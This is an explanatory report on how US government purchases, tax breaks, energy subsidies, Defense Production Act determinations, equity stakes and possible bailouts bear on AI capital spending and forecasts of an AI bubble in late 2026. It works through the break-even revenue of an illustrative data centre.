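# How geopolitics and national security affect AI investment and forecasts of an AI bubble

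## What is an AI bubble, and how could governments affect one?

An AI bubble is a period in which the share prices of AI companies, or the investment those prices help to finance, rise well above what the companies' future earnings can justify. Whether one exists in late 2026 is disputed. Four American technology companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion this year, mostly on data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. The companies expect revenue from customers to cover it eventually. Sceptics doubt that enough customers will come, or that they will come before the chips are obsolete.

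Most forecasts of an AI bubble compare spending on AI with the commercial revenue it generates, and governments complicate that comparison. The United States, China and several Gulf states treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power. They buy AI services, give tax relief, take shares in companies and decide who may buy advanced chips. One argument is that if states want AI for strategic reasons, investment will continue even if it never becomes profitable. Judging that argument requires some idea of how much profit the spending requires and what would happen if that profit didn't appear.

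### What a data centre has to earn

An asset's fundamentals are the cash that investors can reasonably expect from it and the risk attached to that cash. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, write the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is the fundamental value and B, the bubble, is the rest. A buyer may rationally pay for B as long as she expects somebody else to pay more for it later, so a bubble can last for years even if every buyer is rational. Nobody can observe F, so analysts have to estimate it from guesses about the future, and the same price can look absurd under one set of guesses and fair under another.

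The usual method is a discounted cash flow calculation. Money due later is worth less than money now, because the investor could have used it elsewhere in the meantime and because it may never arrive. If investors want 10% a year, $1.10 due in a year's time is worth $1 today. An asset that pays C₁ after one year, C₂ after two and so on for n years is worth

V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + … + Cₙ/(1+r)ⁿ

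where r is the yearly return that investors demand.

Take a small data centre with 10,000 chips. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a study from the bank Goldman Sachs, assume $80,500 for each chip with its share of the server around it, 3,000 watts of power per chip, $15 million of building per megawatt and $2,500 of new power supply per kilowatt. At those prices the chips cost $805 million, the building $450 million and the power supply $75 million, or $1.33 billion altogether. (This leaves out the extra power for cooling.)

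The building should last about 20 years and the power supply 25. Suppose the chips last five, and investors want 10%. The chips then have to bring in about $212 million a year. The first of those payments is worth $193 million today and the fifth only $132 million, and the five together come to $805 million. The building and the power supply add another $61 million a year. Allow $50 million for electricity, staff and repairs, which is purely an illustrative figure, and the data centre breaks even on revenue of about $323 million a year. The answer moves a good deal with the life of the chips:

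| Chips last | Revenue needed each year | Price per chip per hour, at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $435 million | $4.96 |
| 5 years | $323 million | $3.69 |
| 7 years | $276 million | $3.16 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, releases a new generation every year, and an old chip is no longer worth the cost of its electricity once a newer one does the same work far more cheaply. But Lee and Greenbaum point out that older Nvidia chips still rent at prices that suggest useful lives of at least five or six years, though they concede that a shortage of computing capacity may explain those prices. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If three years is closer to the truth, Alphabet is currently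 reporting too much profit.

If the revenue is $270 million instead of $323 million, the data centre still covers its running costs several times over, so the owner has good reason to keep it running. But the chips are worth only about $600 million to an investor, a quarter less than they cost. Someone has lost about $200 million, even though all the computing capacity is still there.

### The totals in late 2026

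Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for AI capex in 2026 is $765 billion. They derived it in spring 2026 from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales, and they say it is a reference point for testing assumptions, not a forecast. A broader estimate by Goldman Sachs' economists in August, *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), puts AI investment at about $1 trillion worldwide this year, including $581 billion in the United States, or 1.8% of American GDP. This estimate includes private companies and companies outside the US, and subtracts what the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, were already spending in 2022, before the boom.

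The most recent company figures are from the end of October. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscaler capex above $1 trillion in 2027, according to the business news site Zawya. Goldman Sachs observes that AI investment would still be within the 2–5% of GDP at which earlier technology build-outs peaked. Some of those build-outs ended in crashes, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

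Revenue is harder to measure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended 2025 with about $20 billion of annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Goswami (2026) in *The AI Investment Cycle*. Its revenue has grown very fast since. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Google Cloud's revenue also more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

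Adding all these together would count some of the money twice. OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of their revenue renting computers from the cloud companies, and Nvidia's sales are the same capex, recorded by the seller. Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. The European Central Bank warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

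The data centre above needs yearly revenue of about 24% of what it cost. Goldman Sachs puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of this year, which at the same ratio would need roughly $440 billion a year. That is several times the July figure for the two leading developers, and each year's capex raises it. This rough comparison may overstate the shortfall, because some of the equipment is not yet running and companies include some AI earnings in advertising and search without reporting them separately. However, it also leaves out what AI developers have to pay for research. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to sustain its plans and would fall $800 billion short, as Goswami notes. Revenue may well grow enough to close a gap of this size, but it has to do so quickly, because the chips bought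 in 2026 have perhaps five years to earn back their cost.

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything out of their own cash, so they could afford to wait. *The economics of the AI boom*, an undated online analysis, estimates that internal cash covers only around 60% of the 2026 build-out. Corporate bonds supply 22%, and the remaining 18% comes from private lenders and from separate legal entities whose debts do not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts. Borrowing therefore pays for about 40%, up from almost nothing in 2023. The exact split is uncertain, but borrowing has clearly grown. Hyperscalers' bond issuance rose from $20 billion to $109 billion in 2025, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. Fitzgerald finds that the free cash flow of the four biggest spenders, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in the year to September 2026.

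The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first looked closely at this borrowing in November, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarises its findings in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade bonds (those rating agencies consider fairly safe) from non-financial companies. Dividing the $680 billion by the capex figures would not give the share of capex funded by debt, because the total covers many borrowers besides the hyperscalers and leaves out some private deals, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains.

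In addition to the debt, the Fed found over $3 trillion of commitments by seven large technology companies. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not started yet. The rest is contracts that oblige a company to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered, and guarantees to cover the shortfall if equipment loses its resale value. For example, Meta is putting up 20% of the $41 billion that two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The $3 trillion is a maximum, spread over many years, and the Fed cautions against comparing it directly with debt.

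### What "the bubble bursts" can mean

People who expect the AI bubble to burst may mean any of five events: share prices fall, companies cut capital spending, lenders lose money, companies fail, or technical progress slows. Each event makes the others more likely, but in the dot-com and telecom crash at the start of the century, they coincided less than one might expect.

Goswami gives the main figures. The Nasdaq, a stock index full of technology companies, rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002. During the boom, American telecom companies laid some 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable. At the peak, 85–95% of it was dark, meaning it carried no traffic, so there was little point in laying more. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002, about two years after share prices peaked, and most of the investors who had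 financed the cable lost their money. Cisco, which sold the network equipment and was briefly the most valuable company in the world, lost most of its market value but survived. The internet kept improving throughout. The cable stayed in the ground, and by 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that companies could build businesses on it that would have made no sense before.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996. He was broadly right, but anyone who sold shares because of his warning missed more than three years of gains.

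Share prices and capex diverged again in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst trading day in its history, after its earnings and revenue missed analysts' expectations. Alphabet left its 2026 capex plans unchanged and said spending would increase significantly in 2027. By 20 November the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was 10% below its record. Microsoft, meanwhile, had cut its planned capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its shares rose. The company said it still had more demand than it could serve. A fall in capex alone is therefore poor evidence that a bubble has burst.

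A bust would also hurt some companies and lenders more than others. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, so a bad bet on AI would hurt their shareholders without threatening their survival. Goswami likens OpenAI and Anthropic to the telecom companies of the 1990s because the two AI companies rely on outside investors to keep going. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier slices of data centre debt, and that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them. A government might step in to protect that part of the financial system even if it had no interest in AI.

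A government that cares about AI as a source of national power has an interest in data centres, engineers and better models, but much less reason to protect AI companies' share prices. In principle, it could let investors lose everything and still keep the computing capacity, much as the United States kept its fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s.

### How governments enter the calculation

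A government can change the arithmetic in six ways:

- It can add revenue, by buying AI services for its armed forces or its civil service.
- It can lower costs, with tax relief, grants, or cheap land and power.
- It can absorb losses, by rescuing a company after the event or by promising lenders beforehand that it will repay them (a backstop).
- It can open or close markets, above all by deciding which countries may buy advanced chips.
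- It can invest public money without seeking the return that a private investor would want.
- It can stop projects, by refusing a building permit or a grid connection, or by restricting what AI companies may do.

The small data centre needs $323 million in revenue a year. If it earns only $270 million, a government contract worth $53 million a year would cover the shortfall. A public guarantee could also help by making the project safe enough that investors accept a 6% return instead of 10%, which would lower the revenue it needs by 11%, to about $286 million. But if the chips then last three years instead of five, it would need about $396 million even with the guarantee. Such support can rescue a slightly unprofitable project but does little for one whose basic assumptions were wrong.

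The strong form of the claim that governments will keep the boom going is that state commitment will sustain AI investment whatever the commercial returns. Break-even revenue would then hardly matter and would be the wrong basis for a forecast. For this to be true, governments would have to supply, or credibly promise, enough to cover a shortfall that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and keep doing so through elections and budget crises.

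In the weak form, returns still determine whether there is a correction, meaning a large fall in prices or investment towards what fundamentals justify. Governments influence when it comes, how large it is and who bears the loss. This form requires far less of governments. A tax break that delays some cancellations would count, as would a guarantee that moves a loss from bondholders to taxpayers. Public support could also draw in more money and make the eventual fall worse, because people take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

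The boom so far cannot distinguish between the two forms of the claim, because revenue and capex have risen together, which is compatible with both. Stronger evidence would come if returns disappointed and private investors pulled back, but building continued.

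## How much AI investment do governments pay for?

The United States government pays directly for very little AI investment. Its AI purchases in public records come to a few billion dollars a year at most, compared with the roughly $765 billion companies are spending. It does more through the tax system and by supporting power lines and power stations, but official estimates of that help don't separate AI from other industries. The Pentagon has asked for much larger sums for 2027, but by late November Congress looked unlikely to provide most of them.

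### What the Pentagon and civilian agencies buy

A headline about government AI spending can refer to very different amounts. A budget request is what the administration wants to spend, and an appropriation is what Congress allows. An obligation is a legal commitment, such as a signed order, and the payment comes later. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may order under a contract, and actual orders may be far lower.

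The figures reported for the best-known awards are the most the government could spend. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes them as two-year contracts, so the four companies together could earn an average of at most $400 million a year. The announcement gave no figure for actual orders, and Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, a data-analysis company, is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. But it merges dozens of older contracts, so much of that money is not new, and a good part of it pays for ordinary software.

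Civilian agencies have sometimes paid almost nothing for AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1 per agency. They made the offers through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. At that price the companies were subsidising the government, presumably in the hope of larger contracts later.

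For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Most of this was for vehicles: $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for autonomous ships and boats, and $734 million for underwater craft. These vehicles contain some AI, but buying them adds little to demand for data centres. That leaves about $1.6 billion for everything else, including software.

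The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, lists $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", $2.4 billion for a largely classified programme of "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the department's use of AI. These add up to $48.9 billion. A further $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them, of which only $4.5 billion is for the software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together.

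The $46 billion would change how the Pentagon gets its computing capacity. Its branches now buy clusters of AI chips separately, which the department considers wasteful. It wants large shared computing centres in the United States and near its regional commands abroad, and smaller ones in containers for use in the field. The government would own much of this capacity, though some money would go to facilities that contractors own and run. Nvidia would benefit whoever owns the facilities, but a cloud company might lose business if the Pentagon stopped renting from it.

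Almost all of this spending would be new. The $4.2 billion procurement part of the programme had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

However, the administration put all $48.9 billion into a one-time request of $350 billion, separate from the regular defence budget. The money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). A few days later, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

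The Senate's regular defence bill rescues part of the request, but most of that money is not for AI. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* puts the total at nearly $69 billion. About $56 billion of that is for long-term munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile shield and F-35 fighters, which leaves about $13 billion. Even if all of the remainder went to AI infrastructure, the Pentagon would get less than a third of the $46 billion. The bill does add $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and had asked for $54.6 billion.

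Even if Congress approves the request, the spending could be spread over several years. Money from a reconciliation bill would give the autonomous warfare group up to five years to sign contracts, according to Defense One (2026), partly because the group has too few contracting officers and lawyers to commit so much in one year. Almost a year after the last such bill, in July 2025, the Pentagon had obligated only 50% of the bill's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

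### Tax relief, land and permits

Governments also support AI companies through tax relief, which involves no purchase or contract. The most important measure is probably the immediate write-off for equipment. A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year. This rule has no expiry date. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets it sooner.

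Deducting the $805 million cost of the small data centre's chips eventually saves $169 million of tax at the federal corporate rate of 21%. To investors who want a 10% annual return, that saving is worth $128 million today if it arrives in five equal yearly instalments, and $154 million if it all arrives after one year. The write-off is therefore worth about $26 million, or 3% of the price of the chips. This is equivalent to an extra $8.5 million of revenue a year for a project that needs $323 million a year. The true gain is slightly smaller because the ordinary tax schedule already favours the early years.

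The effect on cash is larger. In the first year the owner pays $135 million less tax than if she deducted the cost in equal instalments, and she pays that much more over the next four years. This helps hyperscalers, whose free cash flow has fallen sharply. It helps loss-making AI developers less, because a deduction saves a company nothing until it has taxable profits.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2025 that the write-off would cost about $363 billion over ten years, an average of $36 billion a year. That total covers every industry that buys equipment, from farming to airlines.

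A second measure is a tax credit that now pays back 35% of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory in the United States. It cuts the owner's cost for a $20 billion factory to about $13 billion, which raises the return far more than the write-off does. When Congress created the credit in 2022, at a rate of 25%, the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years. Congress raised the rate in 2025 but kept the original deadline, so companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. The credit does not cover data centres, and most advanced AI chips still come from Taiwan, so it has probably done little so far to make AI computing cheaper.

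President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the power plants and lines that serve them. Trump told agencies to exempt more of these projects from lengthy environmental reviews and told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer federal sites, but he did not commit a specific sum of money.

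Cheap land saves little when chips are 60% of the cost, but avoiding delays can save a great deal. If the small data centre's building and power supply, which cost $525 million, sit unused for a year awaiting a permit or grid connection, investors lose $52 million at a 10% annual cost of capital. That is twice the value of the tax write-off. If the chips have also arrived, the loss rises to $133 million, and the chips lose a year of their short useful lives. It is uncertain how often the order prevents such delays, because most data centres are on private land and need most of their approvals from states, counties and utilities.

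### Power and the Defense Production Act

The Energy Department supports AI mostly by helping others to produce and deliver electricity. Its website for data centre developers, *Powering America's AI Future*, lists a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, up to $800 million towards small reactors in Tennessee and Michigan, and $2.7 billion for uranium enrichment. Transformer Technology's *Texas Grid Upgrades Gain $3.26B DOE Support* reports that the department is also providing $3.26 billion for grid upgrades in Texas, which the energy secretary, Chris Wright, justified partly by the needs of AI.

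In April 2026 Trump also allowed the department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can direct or finance production he judges necessary for national defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains its two most used parts. Title I lets the government make companies fill certain orders first. A transformer manufacturer, for example, might have to serve American customers before foreign ones. Title III lets the government pay to expand production, through grants, loans, purchases or promises to purchase.

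Before using Title III, the president has to determine three things: that the goods are essential to national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply them in time by itself, and that Title III is the most cost-effective way to get them. Trump issued five such determinations on 20 April. Three concern coal, petroleum and natural gas. The two that matter most for data centres are these:

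- The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers the electricity grid, including transformers, power lines, substations, circuit breakers and the materials and tools for making them.
- The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers large-scale energy infrastructure. It extends to engineering, site preparation, permitting and finance for the risky early stages of a project.

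Trump mentioned neither AI nor data centres in these two documents, but both kinds of support could raise a data centre's return. A promise to buy transformers makes building a transformer factory less risky, and more factories shorten the wait for a grid connection. A cheap loan to a power plant lowers the return the plant must earn and may lower the price of its electricity.

The determinations came with no money. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy* adds that the Act's fund can carry over only $750 million at a time, too little for large energy programmes. Congress had provided $1 billion for the Act in the July 2025 law, and part of that may already have gone to a rare-earth mining company, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon asked for another $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly a hundred times the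 previous year's amount, but $30 billion of that depends on the same stalled reconciliation bill as the AI infrastructure funding.

So far the Department of Energy has offered much more Defense Production Act money to coal than to the grid. In June it announced up to $500 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and new coal export facilities. In October it offered up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to the Act as an earlier infrastructure grant ran out, so some of the power-line money may only replace that grant. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidise whichever industries they favour. The money for coal exports fits his argument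 well, since it is hard to see how exporting coal helps the American grid.

These energy programmes total about $8 billion over several years. That figure combines a loan with grants and maximum amounts, and homes and factories will also use the electricity the programmes fund, so it is a generous upper limit on what they contribute to AI.

Ordinary electricity customers may be contributing on a similar scale. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions up to three years ahead to pay power plants to be available. The auction for 2027–28 cost $16.4 billion. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor estimated the auction would have cost $6.5 billion less without data centres, with nearly all of the difference due to data centres that were not yet running. The estimate is rough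 because the auction had a price ceiling and floor, and because it assumes that power companies would have offered about the same supply without data centres. Data centres also pay part of the bill. In March 2026 the large technology companies promised the White House that they would pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need, but Sofi points out that no single regulator can hold them to it.

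### If companies cut a third of their spending

If investors lost patience and companies cut the $765 billion of capital spending by a third, spending would fall by $255 billion. The table compares federal spending on AI with that drop.

| Federal AI spending | Kind of figure | Amount a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four contracts of July 2025 | Ceiling | $0.4 billion | 0.2% |
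| AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026, without drones, ships and underwater craft | Request | $1.6 billion | 0.6% |
| AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026, everything | Request | $13.4 billion | 5% |
| AI lines for fiscal 2027, spread over five years | Request, now unlikely to pass | $9.8 billion | 4% |
| AI lines for fiscal 2027, all spent in one year | Request, now unlikely to pass | $48.9 billion | 19% |

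The table understates the government's contribution in one way, because purchases of AI services are revenue, and a dollar of yearly revenue can support more than a dollar of investment. The small data centre needs yearly revenue equal to 24% of its cost, so each dollar of yearly purchases supports about $4 of capex if the purchases continue for as long as the chips last. On this basis, the four contracts would support $1.6 billion of capex if the Pentagon ordered the maximum and renewed them for five years. The $9.8 billion a year would support about $40 billion.

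To replace the whole $255 billion, the government would have to buy $62 billion of computing a year for five years. That is large but not impossible for a country with a defence budget of about $1 trillion, but it would make up for only one year of lower investment. If companies kept their capex a third lower for five years, the government would have to add another $62 billion to its annual purchases each year, reaching $310 billion in the fifth.

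All these figures exclude classified purchases. The intelligence agencies surely buy some AI, but their purchases would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Tax relief can't fill the gap either. The write-off for all American industries averages $36 billion a year, a seventh of $255 billion, and AI companies get only part of it. It also shrinks when companies need it most, since a company that buys a third fewer chips has a third less to write off.

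### Would struggling AI companies turn to defence?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that if the bubble burst, AI companies might increasingly pursue defence and national security contracts. They would be under financial pressure and find consumer markets too uncertain, while government spending is more reliable. Alternatively, they might shrink and raise their prices. Its evidence is the four contracts of July 2025. It presents all this as one possible future and gives no revenue figures.

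The reasoning is plausible for an individual company. A developer with a few hundred million dollars of revenue could survive on one large Pentagon contract, especially if it laid off half its staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count. Their two Pentagon contracts could bring in at most $200 million a year, or 0.2% of that. To replace a tenth of their revenue, the two companies would need defence contracts worth fifty times as much as these.

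Military customers may also be less reliable than Chatham House assumes. By November, the April request for $46 billion for AI infrastructure looked likely to fail, even though the Pentagon considered AI as important as before. Contractors can also fall out with the government, as Anthropic did.

Part of the scenario is also out of date, because language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, when Chatham House thought they were reaching a plateau. But its argument about defence would still hold, because even very capable models might earn too little to cover their costs. The most likely version of the scenario combines its two outcomes, with the AI industry shrinking and selling a larger share of its output to the military. That would keep some developers in business, but most of the planned data centres would not be built.

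### Can small purchases have large effects?

People who think governments sustain the boom can argue that government purchases matter for reasons other than their size. A purchase may guarantee a new product its first customer, as purchases by NASA and the military did for early computer chips. It may also encourage private investment by showing that the government is committed to an industry.

The first effect is real but probably modest for AI. Suppose the government rents a fifth of the small data centre for five years, at $65 million a year. Lenders trust the government to pay, so they might accept 6% interest on a loan against this income instead of 10%. That raises the income's present value from $245 million to $272 million, a gain of about 2% of the project's cost. The contract would be worth far more if that space would otherwise stand empty, but AI companies already have many paying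 customers, and lenders trust a long lease to Microsoft or Google almost as much as one to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon clearly believes that its spending can signal demand to companies. Its 2027 request includes $16.9 billion for buying drones under the heading "Asset Purchases and Industrial Demand Signal". The Senate Appropriations Committee agrees that steady demand encourages companies to invest in new capacity, but it considers one-time money a poor way to show such demand, writing that "the surest way to demonstrate consistent demand is consistent budgeting." The committee has an interest in this argument because it controls the annual budget, and it is writing mainly about munitions, which almost no one but governments buys. The argument still counts against the AI request, which was entirely one-time money.

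Events since April suggest that AI companies weren't waiting for this signal. Their capex kept rising, and in late October, when Congress still hadn't approved the $46 billion, the four largest spenders planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. This is weak evidence, because companies may be responding to a more general belief that Washington wants them to win. But it does show that the boom could continue without the largest AI purchase the government has proposed.

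The electricity grid is the best evidence that small sums of government money can matter. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) describes power lines that would carry an extra 290 megawatts, one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades, for up to $50 million of federal money. At the small data centre's cost of $44 million per megawatt, 290 megawatts is enough for almost $13 billion of data centres. Homes, factories and military bases will use much of that power, but where a project lacks only a power line, a small grant can allow hundreds of times as much private investment. This works only while companies are eager to build. If they cut their plans by a third because customers are not paying enough, many places will have spare power, and companies won't buy more chips because of another power line.

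## Would the US government rescue AI companies?

In a severe crash, the US government would probably help the banks and other lenders that had financed AI, and it might pay to keep some data centres running. It is much less likely to save the shareholders of a failed AI company. Saving them would usually require new money from Congress, and the Democrats who take control there in January have little desire to provide it. But lenders charge lower interest when they think a rescue is possible, so even a hint from an official can affect how much companies build.

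### The backstop remark

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Lenders would charge less interest on data centres and chips if the government stood behind the loans. Tangermann, in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, describes how quickly she retreated. Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. (He made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees.)

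OpenAI had reason to want cheap loans. It had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and annualised revenue of about $20 billion.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A few weeks later he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report opposing any rescue, presents the later post as a sign that a quiet campaign for a bailout had begun.

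Sacks's two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single company and the second about the whole industry. An investor could reasonably conclude that Washington would let OpenAI fail alone but step in if many AI companies failed together. Economists call this problem "too many to fail". It gives companies a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, since a company that fails alone gets no help.

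### Government stakes in Intel and perhaps OpenAI

The Trump administration took a stake of just under 10% in the American chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government had already awarded Intel $8.9 billion in grants and other funding that it had not yet paid. In exchange for this money, it took 433 million new shares at $20.47 each. Intel therefore got little money beyond what it was already due, and its other shareholders were left with a smaller share of the company. The government can also buy up to another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, so the administration evidently cared a good deal about who owned them.

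The government has since taken stakes in several mining companies and in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) also lists IBM. Trump said this autumn that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. That gain would require a share price of about $159, nearly eight times what the government paid.

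Talks about AI developers became public in June 2026, when Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Stan found no clear legal mechanism for either plan.

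In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The talks were at an early stage (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Altman's idea was that the other leading AI companies would each give 5% too, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

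Trump's latest public position is vague. In an interview on 28 September, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both deny having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

A company that donated a stake to the government would receive no cash for its shares, so the deal would not help it pay for data centres. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion, which would give the government some reason to want the company to survive. But the government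 would have paid nothing for those shares, and a rescue could easily cost more than they were worth. If the government owned 5% of every leading developer, as Altman proposed, it would lose even less from OpenAI's failure, because much of OpenAI's business would go to other companies in which the government held shares. The plan might therefore do more to protect the industry from strict regulation than to protect OpenAI from bankruptcy.

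### Trump's intervention at Nvidia

In November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had left on or about 12 November after disclosures about his private life raised national-security questions. Accounts differ on how he left. Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026) calls it a resignation and Reuters' *Trump intervenes as Nvidia reinstates Huang* (2026) says he stepped down, but Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) compares his case to that of a chief executive whose board fired him.

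Huang offered to return the following week, and the board turned him down. Trump's officials then spent a weekend working to reinstate Huang and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Officials told CBS News that Trump acted out of concern for the economy. On Sunday 22 November he publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, and on Monday the board announced it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. He also said the government had looked into Huang's return and found no risk to national security. Senators from both parties questioned that claim.

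Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that Monday, at $165.57. This implies a price of about $125 on the Friday before, 48% below October's record of $239.24. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO With Trump's Backing* (2026) reports a gain of nearly $1 trillion in market value. The shares had still recovered only a little over a third of their loss since the record.

This jump also reflected the return of Huang, who had run Nvidia for more than thirty years, so it doesn't measure the value of state support alone. If investors thought the company was worth a quarter less without him, his return would raise the price by 33%, enough to account for the whole jump. Investors also learned that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, which reduced the company's legal risk. Other chip companies' shares rose too, but those companies depend on Nvidia's success,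 so their gains don't isolate the effect of state support either.

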